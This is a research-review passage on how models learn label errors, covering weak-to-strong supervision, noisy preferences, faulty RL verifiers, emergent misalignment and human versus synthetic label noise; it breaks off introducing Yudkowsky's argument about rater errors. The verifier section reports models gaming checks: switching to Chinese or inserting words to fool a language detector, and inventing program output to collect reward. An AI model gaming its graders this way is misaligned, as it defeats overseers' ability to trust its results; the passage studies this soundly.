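Tests that add a competing cue to correctly labelled data resemble label-noise tests but measure something different. In the simplest version, two features, such as an object's shape and colour, predict the label equally well. The experimenter then tests the network on inputs where the two features disagree, or examines which of them its representation contains. Nothing in the training data favours the intended feature, say shape, so a network that relies on colour instead has not made a mistake. In a label-noise test, correctly labelled cats contradict the mislabelled ones, and the test shows how the network handles the contradiction.

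Hermann and Lampinen found that networks do not learn two equally predictive features equally well. When shape and colour both determined the label, a linear classifier could recover colour almost perfectly from the trained network but recovered shape less accurately. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than before training. When shape and texture both determined the label, shape was easier to recover. The features ranked in the same order by how easily a linear classifier could recover them from the untrained network, whose weights were random.

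In some of their experiments, networks also suppressed a feature that predicted the label better in favour of one that was easier to extract. A network may therefore fail to repeat an error pattern it could have learned, because an easier feature explains most of the labels. Measuring how easy the relevant features are to recover before training would give some warning of this.

In 2026, researchers turned the idea into a numerical scale for text. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to separate two groups of passages that differed in two ways at once, such as computer code with Spanish text and ordinary prose in English. They then tested it on Spanish prose and on code with English text. The model had learned to separate the languages and not code from prose. Across 37 features, they could give each one a single number, its feature strength $s$, so that

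$$\text{preference for } A \text{ over } B \approx s_A - s_B$$

where the preference is measured in log-odds. The scale works like chess ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. For pairs of features left out of the calculation, it predicted the winner 92% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

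The strengths depend on the training method. Linear classifiers fitted to the model's internal outputs gave strengths that were only weakly related to those from fine-tuning. An instruction that named the intended feature usually moved the fine-tuned model toward that feature, but had almost no effect on the linear classifiers.

In a label-noise test, the experimenter could use feature strength to choose which group of passages gets wrong labels. A model should easily learn the pattern if the errors fall on passages in Spanish, but if they fall on passages containing a lie, it may barely be able to distinguish them from random errors. The experiments on feature strength used no wrong labels, so the experimenter would still have to check this by training the same model to recognise each group directly.

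## Running the test on language models

An experimenter can run the test on a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further after it has learned from a large body of text. In a simple counterpart to the cats labelled "dog", the experimenter changes the label on 30% of the positive product reviews in a dataset to "negative", fine-tunes the model on all the reviews and looks at how it classifies new positive ones. The predictions for majority-followers and samplers stay the same, but the earlier training adds possible explanations for the results that do not arise for an image network trained from scratch.

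### What changes with a pretrained model

A pretrained model may already be able to do the task. If it still classifies positive reviews correctly after fine-tuning, it may have learned the majority label or just retained that ability. As with the cats, a noise rate above 50% distinguishes these explanations because it makes the majority label wrong.

Testing the model before fine-tuning also helps, but a low score can be misleading. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested three models on classifying reviews as positive or negative. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-0.5B scored 70%, while GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B scored about 0% and 1%. Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B probably did not answer in the expected form. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, or fitting a linear classifier to the model's internal activations, would give a fairer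 estimate of what a model has already learned.

Pretraining also makes patterns easier to pick up. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) summarises work finding that pretraining acts like a multiplier on the size of the fine-tuning set. A pretrained model may therefore recognise a subgroup from a few examples, so the control run with group names has to start from the same pretrained model.

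Fine-tuning is usually short, often between one and five epochs, so the model may never fit all its wrong labels. If it doesn't, the conjecture about interpolating networks does not directly apply.

Finally, label errors can depend on features of the text instead of its class. An experimenter can mislabel the longest reviews, those in Spanish, or those that contain a certain phrase, without asking anyone to annotate subgroups. In tasks where the model writes its answer, the wrong "label" may be a whole text with its own style.

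### Weak-to-strong training

The wrong labels can also come from another model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this design at OpenAI to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on true labels, and let it label a second set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
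3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the student's position between the other two:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

All three accuracies are measured on true test labels. If the supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 80%, the PGR is (80 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 0.5. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers would score 70% and have a PGR of zero.

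PGR does not show where the student's remaining errors come from. For that, Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. With two possible labels, simple counting turns agreement into the share of inputs that both get wrong:

$$\text{both wrong} = \frac{\text{agreement} + 1 - \text{supervisor} - \text{student}}{2}$$

In the example, if the student and supervisor agreed on 90% of inputs, both would be wrong on 20% of all inputs, so every error of the student would also be an error of the supervisor. If they agreed on 62%, both would be wrong on 6%, which is what chance alone would produce. Whenever agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the supervisor shares more than half of the student's errors.

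Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were correct, so the students shared their supervisors' errors well beyond chance. Some of these errors may be on hard questions that the students would have got wrong anyway.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On 22 language tasks, each converted to a choice between two labels, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On chess puzzles, the PGR was above 40% for some small gaps between supervisor and student, and near zero for the smallest supervisors. For predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, the PGR was usually about 10%.

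EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the design with Qwen1.5-0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. It found a positive PGR on all 21 data sets where the models left room for improvement.

### Learning the supervisor's errors within one epoch

Burns and colleagues tracked accuracy on true labels during training. When the two models were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising until the end. When the student was much larger, it often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch.

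To measure the loss, they used the true labels to choose the best point to stop training, which would be impossible in the situation they have in mind. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the ChatGPT preference task. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 points of accuracy apart, 15 points of PGR correspond to 3 points of accuracy.

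Using noisy held-out labels to decide when to stop training worked well for Toner and Storkey's image networks, but here, as with the landed airplanes, copying the errors also raises the score on the held-out labels.

The fall comes from the labels, not from memorising repeated examples. On the preference task the student trained for a single epoch, so it saw each comparison once, and the test used other comparisons. A supervisor's label is a fixed function of the text, so every new labelled example is further evidence of how the supervisor would answer. With unlimited fresh examples, the best fit to the labels is the supervisor itself, and the PGR is zero. Image classifiers also tend to be right first and wrong later, but when the label errors are placed at random, they need repeated examples to learn them. The language tasks are weaker evidence, since training on them lasted two epochs.

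Larger students agreed with the supervisor less often on test inputs that it got wrong, even though they had more capacity to imitate it. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models do not easily fit the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. In EleutherAI's probabilistic version of this idea, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the true one, but the student's prior strongly favors the true one.

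An extra term in the loss makes use of this preference. It trains the student partly on its own current answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, $f$ is the student's probabilities, $f_w$ is the supervisor's probabilities, and $\hat f$ is the student's answers rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students imitated fewer of the supervisor's errors. The gain may occur only with large models. EleutherAI saw an improvement on 16 of 21 data sets, too few to rule out chance.

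### Equal error rates, different errors

Appendix E of the same paper comes closest to the test in this report. Burns and colleagues held the share of wrong labels fixed and changed which labels were wrong.

Their first experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions. A mid-sized model represented each question as a list of numbers, and they fitted linear classifiers to these lists. The supervisor classifiers used only the first $k$ numbers and the student classifiers used more, so a student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the additional numbers zero weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labelled the other 13,000.

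When trained on these perfectly imitable errors, students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors, and their rate of agreement with the supervisors was well above the supervisors' accuracy. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the training set was finite and the fit included a light penalty on large weights.

Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped true labels until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. This time the students became much more accurate than the labels they were trained on. In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from one supervisor, the classifier with 300 numbers. The students were about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. In the same training run and on the same questions, the students had reproduced the supervisor's systematic errors but not the random ones.

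The second experiment fine-tuned whole models. For each task there were six sets of labels, all with the error rate of a real supervisor.

| Labels that are wrong | What a student must detect to repeat the errors |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own mistakes | Whatever misled the smaller model |
| Random examples | Nothing; the errors have no pattern |
| The longest prompts | Length |
| The shortest prompts | Length |
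| Those on which the ceiling model is least confident | Difficulty, as the larger model experiences it |
| Those on which the ceiling model is most confidently right | How clear the answer is |

PGR varied greatly between these sets. With random flips, students often improved throughout training and did not learn the errors. With a real supervisor's mistakes, students often became more accurate at first and later learned the mistakes. When the longest prompts were mislabelled, students learned the errors much faster.

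Mislabelling the longest prompts resembles labelling every landed airplane an automobile. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, the longest 30% of prompts all have the wrong label, and no correctly labelled prompts of similar length contradict them. Short prompts should be about as easy for the student to pick out. Results for the two sets based on confidence are harder to predict. When the student is unsure of an answer, it knows little that conflicts with a wrong label. Wrong labels on the questions it is most confident about do conflict with what it knows, but it may also be able to detect its own confidence and use it to predict which labels are wrong.

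This design cannot distinguish a model that predicts the majority label from one that samples labels in proportion to their frequency, because every label in the affected group is wrong. Flipping the labels on 30% and then 60% of the longest prompts would separate the two.

In a last experiment, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's errors easy to copy. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer as the user's opinion, so every prompt contained a cue that matched the training label. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the additional loss term, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

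A model that gave wrong answers after fine-tuning on weak labels could still contain information about the right ones. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy when fitted to the original pretrained model and 78% when fitted to a model fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the true classes easier to read from the model's last layer, much as Bai and colleagues found for images with mislabelled subgroups.

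### When a student copies errors

Most theory of label noise assumes that inputs are mislabeled partly by chance. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this does not describe a supervisor that is itself a model. The model gives each input the same label every time, so some inputs are always mislabeled, and a class-level noise matrix does not capture this.

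The analysis relies on neighbourhoods, such as all the fluent paraphrases of a sentence. If the student usually gives neighbours the same answer, copying a wrong label will tend to make it give that answer to correctly labelled neighbours too, which raises its training loss. Copying therefore reduces training loss overall only where mislabelled examples have few correctly labelled neighbours.

The formal condition, called expansion, requires every large enough group of correctly labelled examples to have many mislabelled examples among its neighbours. If the group makes up 40% of the correct examples in a class, its neighbours must include more than $c \times 40\%$ of the mislabelled ones, for some constant $c$. Without this condition, if 20% of the labels are wrong and a student disagrees with 5% of them, its true error could be up to 25%. Expansion lowers this limit, and Lang and colleagues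 show how to check the condition on a finite sample.

The theory fits Appendix E quite well. A paraphrase of a long prompt is usually long too, so when the longest prompts are mislabelled, their neighbours are mostly mislabelled as well. By contrast, prompts whose labels are flipped at random have correctly labelled neighbours. The theory also shows why the choice of student matters. Lang and colleagues describe a supervisor that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can learn exactly this rule, but one that starts from a pretrained representation of sentences does better than the rule, even on reviews with neither word.

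Expansion does not explain why accuracy peaks and then falls. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, get this behaviour from two-layer networks in which only the top layer trains. The student is much wider than the teacher and has unlimited examples with the teacher's labels, so repetition plays no role here either. Training picks up different components of the teacher's answers at different speeds. Apart from the units of time, the student has learned the fraction

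$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

of a component with strength $\lambda$ after time $t$. Suppose the true rule has strength 1 and the teacher's errors have strength 0.01. At $t = 5$ the student has learned 99% of the rule and 5% of the errors. At $t = 500$ it has learned 99% of the errors too, and has become a copy of its teacher.

The gain can be large if training stops at the right time. In one series of simulations with linear networks, the teacher had a loss of 0.05 and the student had a loss of roughly 0.003. Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the gain is limited. If the teacher is as good as its size allows, the student's loss cannot shrink faster than the square of the teacher's.

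Stopping training early is not always necessary. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) study a linear student that fits every weak label and could represent its teacher exactly. The teacher's accuracy is barely above chance. With too few weak labels, the student's accuracy is also near chance, but with enough it approaches 100%, because the true rule stands out more clearly in the student's features than in the teacher's.

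More weak labels help in that model, whereas Burns and colleagues argue that an unlimited supply leads to perfect imitation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports the second view for the cases it studies. It finds the largest gain at an intermediate number of examples, and cites large distillation experiments in which adding teacher-labelled data eventually eliminated the gain. These results depend on different assumptions about the student's features and training, so an experimenter should vary the size of the training set and not expect a general rule.

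Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways a student can outperform its teacher. It can compensate for a teacher that overfitted its data. Its regularisation can suit the true rule better than the teacher's does. It can also learn the easy features of a task from the teacher and rely on its own pretraining for the hard ones. However, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that under assumptions common in this research, training on weak labels leaves an error that cannot be eliminated.

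The most exact account of what the student inherits covers linear students with a squared loss. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split the supervisor's error $e$ into a part $Pe$ that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. For the simplest kind of student,

$$\text{student's error} = A + \lVert Pe \rVert^2$$

where $A$ is the error it would have after training on true labels. The student copies the whole of $Pe$ and drops the rest. In one of their examples, supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, and the student ends up with 3 in one and 6 in the other.

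Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot show whether training on a supervisor's labels will reduce or increase the error. They construct two cases with the same inputs, supervisors' answers and students, but training on the first supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 in one case and increases it by 1 in the other. Distinguishing the cases requires true labels, though a small number may be enough. The formula does not apply directly to fine-tuning a whole language model, which is not linear, but it agrees with the SciQ experiment, where the students kept the errors they could represent and averaged out the random ones.

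### Random flips and patterned flips in current models

Since 2025, researchers have repeated parts of this comparison on other models and kinds of training. Li and Sen flipped labels at fixed rates in a set of Yelp reviews and measured accuracy on true labels:

| Share of labels flipped | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
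| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

A sampler with Qwen2's clean accuracy would score 77%, 68% and 59% at noise rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. Qwen2 scored far above this at 20% and about the same at 40%. The other two models stayed well above a sampler's score at all three rates. All three models were therefore close to majority-followers at 20%. The results at higher rates are harder to interpret, partly because runs seem to vary a lot. For example, Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels wrong than with none. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the reviews hardly changed accuracy.

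Li and Sen also cite earlier work showing that BERT, an older language model, was robust to synthetic label noise but much less robust to realistic errors that depended on the input. Other work they cite found that training only a small set of added parameters makes a model more robust to noisy labels. Burns and colleagues tried one such method, LoRA, against a supervisor's errors and saw no improvement. Limiting a model's capacity may do more to stop it from storing isolated exceptions than from learning a pattern that many examples share.

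Arithmetic allows a cleaner comparison between a model's own errors and random ones. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained a model on sums of up to 10 digits and then, in eight rounds, on its own answers to sums of 11 to 18 digits. For 19-digit sums, the model trained on either its own answers or answers with random replacements. It remained accurate with up to 80% of the labels replaced at random. With equal amounts of data and training, its own answers did more harm than randomly corrupted labels of about the same accuracy.

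Developers also train models on preferences, in which each label says which of two responses is better. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, trained on preferences that were flipped either at random or depending on the length of the responses. Dr. DPO is a variant designed to withstand noisy preferences. The figures are the share of pairs that the trained model ranks correctly:

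| Share of preferences flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flips that depended on length reduced accuracy more at every rate. The robust method did better at 10%, but its accuracy ended below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had probably learned to reverse some of its rankings. Such methods treat examples that fit the general trend as more reliable, so when the errors also form a trend, they can mistake correct labels for errors. Measuring accuracy separately for long and short responses would show whether the model had learned to rank by length.

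Random flips also harm preference training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used a reward model to compare responses from models trained with and without flipped preferences. The model trained with 10% flips won 45.9% of its comparisons against the model trained without flips, and the one trained with 30% flips won 34.5%, where 50% would mean no loss. Flips can cause this loss without following any pattern. If 90% of people prefer one response, randomly flipping 30% of the labels reduces that share to 66%, so training pushes the model less strongly toward the better response.

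A language model can make several kinds of error when it labels data. In named entity recognition, where the task is to mark the names of people, places and so on, it can miss a name or give it the wrong type. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) tested four data sets, each with labels from three language models, and found that no single type of error dominated. Corrections aimed at one type worked better than a uniform correction, so one error rate for the whole data set would be of little use here. However, choosing the right correction required a small set of true labels.

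### Errors in a reward

Reinforcement learning has no fixed labels. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program called a verifier marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a verifier for sums with decimals. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B in a single pass over 32,000 problems. With a correct verifier, the share of right answers rose from about 20% to 90%.

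Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. A verifier that rejected correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. When an extreme version rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

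Accepting wrong answers was much worse. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true one. By about step 50, nearly every answer counted as correct and learning stalled. The reason is in how training scores an answer. It compares the reward $r_i$ with the average for the same problem,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If all the answers to a problem get the same reward, none of them is better than the average, and there is nothing to learn from.

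Other verifiers accepted every answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off lower than usual. When it was "python", they wrote something like a program and made up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common answers containing the word are at the start of training, and whether those answers tend to be better or worse than average when graded by a correct verifier.

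The models did worse when the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier made fewer errors at first. This is probably because one-sided errors pushed the models steadily toward answers that were too high or too low. Unlike the error rate of a fixed set of labels, the verifier's error rate can change during training because it depends on the model's own answers, so a rare error can become the most common outcome. Experimenters should therefore track the verifier's error rate during the run, along with true accuracy.

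Using a correct verifier once every ten steps largely repaired the runs that had levelled off, but the runs that collapsed needed it every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Effects outside the task

Wrong labels can also change how a language model behaves on unrelated questions. When fine-tuning on harmful data in one narrow area makes a model behave harmfully in others, researchers call this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on harmless wrong answers can have the same effect. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning on mildly wrong mathematics made 4% of the answers to unrelated questions misaligned, and fine-tuning on the most clearly wrong data made more than 60% misaligned. The effect was larger the more strongly the model still believed, after training, that its learned answers were wrong.

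*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment, on average, than training it on obviously wrong advice. This differs slightly from the earlier result, but the two need not conflict, since errors that look subtle to a reader may still be obvious to the model. Measuring the model's belief in each answer before and after training would help test this explanation.

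Language models seem to tolerate only a small share of wrong answers in their fine-tuning data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe when only 10% of the data was wrong. Image networks often withstand much more random noise. But GPT-4o was almost perfect on these tasks before fine-tuning, so it had little to gain, and a capable model can detect that the wrong answers share the feature of being wrong. A test on a language model should therefore include questions unrelated to the training task.

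### Attempts to stop the copying

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) assumes that a model will fit systematic errors and describes a way to try to make them removable. During training, the model receives a description of whoever judges its answers, including that judge's weaknesses. When the model is later used, it receives a description of an ideal judge instead. The method requires someone to describe the errors, which is easy for an experimenter who planted them and much harder for anyone else.

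In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) let AI agents at Anthropic search for better methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B and the student was Qwen3-4B. On a dataset of preferences between chat responses, two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel for five days reached 0.97.

One of their methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example. It uses the supervisor's confidence, the student's prediction before training, and how stable that prediction is when the question is reworded. It then trains the student on corrected labels. In effect, it models instance-dependent noise and corrects for it.

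When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The original model's preferences between the responses were too weak to correct the labels, at least when it had to give its choice in a single word. On the mathematics and coding tasks, some agents also found shortcuts that did not use the supervisor, such as picking the most frequent answer to a problem, which is often correct. A high PGR on one data set is therefore weak evidence that a method will stop a different student from copying a different supervisor's errors.

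## Comparing synthetic noise with the errors people make

In nearly all the experiments so far, an experimenter, a program or another model produced the wrong labels. Anyone who trains a model on human judgments needs to know whether people's mistakes have the same effect. Researchers have tested this by collecting human labels for images whose true classes they knew, and comparing the effect of the human errors with that of artificial errors at the same rate.

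### Human labels for CIFAR

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei and colleagues paid crowd workers to label all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers for each image. The three sets of labels had error rates of 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64%, and a majority vote lowered the rate to 9.03%. The researchers also made a deliberately bad set by using a wrong answer wherever at least one worker had given one, which made 40.21% of the labels wrong. Experiments on "human" CIFAR-10 labels with 40% errors use this set, so their labels are much less accurate than one worker's. For CIFAR-100, one worker labelled each image. The workers got 25.60% of the superclasses and 40.20% of the 100 classes wrong.

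The workers made some of the same mistakes. All three agreed on 60.27% of the CIFAR-10 images, and at least one was wrong on 40.21%, so all three chose the same wrong label for about 0.5%. If their errors had been independent and every image equally hard, all three would have been wrong on about 0.55% of images, but they would seldom have chosen the same wrong label. Some of the unanimous answers counted as wrong may be right, since the original labels are not perfect.

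The transition matrix for human errors lies between those for a pair flip and uniform noise. In one of the three sets, 74% of cats are labeled "cat" and 11% "dog", while the rest are spread over the other eight classes. "Dog" accounts for about 42% of the errors on cats, so if the errors kept these proportions, "dog" would overtake "cat" only at an error rate of about 70%. In CIFAR-100, one wrong label was already more common than the right one for pine trees, shrews and streetcars, so a network that learned the most common label for each class would get these classes wrong.

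Human errors also depend on the image. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each true class into five groups of similar images and compared the labels in each group. Class-correlated noise would give the five groups in a class the same error rates, apart from chance. The human labels differed clearly between groups (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). This p-value overstates the certainty because the test treats ten repetitions on the same human labels as separate evidence, but the differences are also easy to see in the researchers' plots.

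To measure the effect on training, they generated synthetic errors with the same transition matrix as the human ones and trained a ResNet-34 on each set. With true labels, the network's test accuracy was 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. With wrong labels, clean test accuracy was as follows:

| Training labels | Share wrong | Human errors | Synthetic errors, same matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
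| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per image | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, worst answers | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker per image | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

With one worker labeling each image, human errors lowered the network's accuracy by about 8 points and synthetic errors by about 2. The two kinds of noise have the same rates and directions, so the difference must come from which images are mislabeled. A sampler would have lost 16 points, so with both kinds of noise the network's top answers were closer to those of a majority-follower.

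The gap in accuracy between training with human errors and training with synthetic ones depends on the data and the training method. It was small on CIFAR-100, where several methods did slightly better with human errors. On CIFAR-10, the method that Liu and colleagues designed to preserve a network's early answers was 0.5 to 1.6 points more accurate with human errors. Some of the supposed errors on CIFAR-100 are arguably correct. For example, workers tended to write "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, but the official label is "flatfish".

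Wei and colleagues also followed the networks for 150 epochs and counted the training images for which a network gave some label a probability above 95%. Networks became confident in wrong labels more readily when people had made the errors. Their explanation is that people tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading pictures.

### Learned or memorised

A network that is confident in a wrong training label may have stored that label, or it may have learned to make the same mistake from other images. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, separated these cases with a definition of memorisation that compares networks trained with and without the image:

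$$\text{mem}(x) = P\big(f(x)=\tilde{y} \mid x \text{ in training}\big) - P\big(f(x)=\tilde{y} \mid x \text{ left out}\big)$$

If a network labels a picture of a cat "dog" only when that picture was in its training set, the score is close to 1. If it gives the same label without having trained on the picture, the score is close to 0, and the network has learned the error from other training data.

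To estimate these probabilities, they took wrongly labelled images from one of the human CIFAR-10 sets and an equal number of correctly labelled ones. They then trained 1,500 ResNet-34 networks, leaving a random 30% of these images out of each network's training data, and repeated the procedure for synthetic errors with the same matrix.

Low scores were more common among the synthetic errors, but this does not necessarily contradict the idea that networks learn human errors as a pattern. A score can be low because the network gives the wrong label whether or not it trained on the image, or because it never gives that label. The synthetic errors mostly had low scores because the networks never learned them. The networks gave the wrong label a high probability in both conditions for many more of the human errors.

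This is some of the most direct evidence that people's errors carry over to images outside the training set, but it lacks one control. A network trained only on true labels might also mislabel some of these pictures because they look like another class. Lim and colleagues note that some of the deer labelled "horse" resemble moose and may not be deer. Running the same images through networks trained on true labels would show how many of the errors came from the human labels.

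### Labels from search engines

Search engines supply another kind of real noise. In *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2020) went back to the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, where each picture is labeled with the search term that found it. After removing pictures similar to the test images, they had 426,500 pictures for the ten classes. They left the labels as they were, although about half were wrong.

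A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures and stopped after about 30 epochs classified 92.15% of test images correctly, compared with 85.2% for one trained on the much smaller original training set. The larger set contained far more correct labels, which made up for the noise. By then, the network had fitted nearly all the correct labels, and its training accuracy was about 65%. If exactly half of the labels were wrong, it had also fitted about 30% of the wrong ones.

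A fairer comparison with synthetic noise used two networks, one trained on 50,000 of the search pictures and the other on the original CIFAR-10 images with 45% of the labels flipped uniformly. The network trained on the search pictures fitted its labels much faster, and training it to the end reduced its test accuracy much less.

Many of the mislabelled search pictures show nothing from any of the ten classes. The search term "mouser", meant to find cats, returned mostly toy guns and pictures from an electronics distributor of that name. "Tomcat" returned images related to a piece of Java software, a species of insect and the F-14 fighter jet. A network can easily learn to label toy guns "cat", and this does little harm on a test set without toy guns. The jets could do more harm, since CIFAR-10 has a class for airplanes.

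Jiang and colleagues (2020) made it possible to vary the rate of real errors. They built versions of two image collections, one with 100 classes of objects and the other with 196 kinds of car, using human-annotated wrong labels instead of synthetic ones, at rates from 0 to 80%. Yilmaz and Heckel say their results are consistent with this work. Wei and colleagues object that human intervention in building such datasets may disturb the original pattern of errors.

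### Why the comparisons disagree

Networks fitted both human errors and search-engine errors faster than synthetic ones, yet the human errors did more harm than the synthetic errors and the search-engine errors did less. The two comparisons differ in more than the source of the labels:

| | Human labels for CIFAR-10 | Search-engine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic noise used for comparison | Same transition matrix | Uniform flips |
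| What the mislabelled images show | One of the ten classes | Often none of the ten |
| Speed of fitting, compared with synthetic noise | Faster | Faster |
| Harm to clean accuracy, compared with synthetic noise | Greater | Smaller |

Networks fit a wrong label sooner when other images with similar features have the same label. Fitting the wrong label does more harm when the test images have those features too. A network that learns to label deer "horse" can repeat the mistake on test images of deer, but it can't repeat the mistake of labelling toy guns "cat" if the test set has no toy guns.

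Another experiment by Yilmaz and Heckel supports this explanation. They trained a network on pictures returned by searches for 100 ImageNet classes with clearly different search terms, and it outperformed a network trained on the original labels. They then added 35 classes, some of which overlapped in meaning with other classes. The network became extremely inaccurate on the overlapping classes, but it still outperformed a network trained on the original labels on most of the rest. For example, it mostly classified ice lollies as ice cream, because searches for the two return many of the same pictures.

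The choice of synthetic noise may also contribute, since Yilmaz and Heckel compared real errors only with uniform flips. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could check a sample of the search pictures by hand and shuffle the wrong labels among the mislabelled pictures. This would keep the toy guns but remove any consistent link between them and the label "cat".

### Building test noise from human errors

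Collecting human labels for every new test is expensive, so Lim and colleagues propose a way to imitate human labelling errors. They examined wrong human labels to which networks assigned a probability above 0.6 even when the image was left out of training. They mapped the images with CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs and places similar images close together. Some of the mislabelled images formed tight groups within their true class, and their wrong label was often that of the nearest other class.

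Their method, cluster-based noise, reproduces this arrangement:

1. Place all the images on the CLIP map and find the centre of each class.
2. Choose several random points within each class.
3. Take every image within a fixed distance of one of these points and give it the label of the nearest other class.

With 35% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, every training method tested was 4.5 to 9 points less accurate under cluster-based noise than under noise placed near the boundaries between classes, a common way to imitate human errors. At roughly twice that noise rate, the difference was 14 to 30 points.

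This test is demanding, but its noise is probably harsher than real human error. Every label in a chosen group is wrong, as with the landed airplanes labelled "automobile", so the training data contain no evidence that similar pictures belong to the true class. By contrast, the crowd workers disagreed on most of the images that any of them got wrong. A more realistic version would mislabel only some of the images in each group, perhaps 30% in one group and 60% in another, at rates estimated from repeated human labels. It would also let the experimenter distinguish networks that sample from the labels given to similar pictures from networks that follow the majority label.

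### Yudkowsky's argument about raters

Human errors matter more when people judge the behaviour of an AI system than when they label photographs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The argument has four steps:

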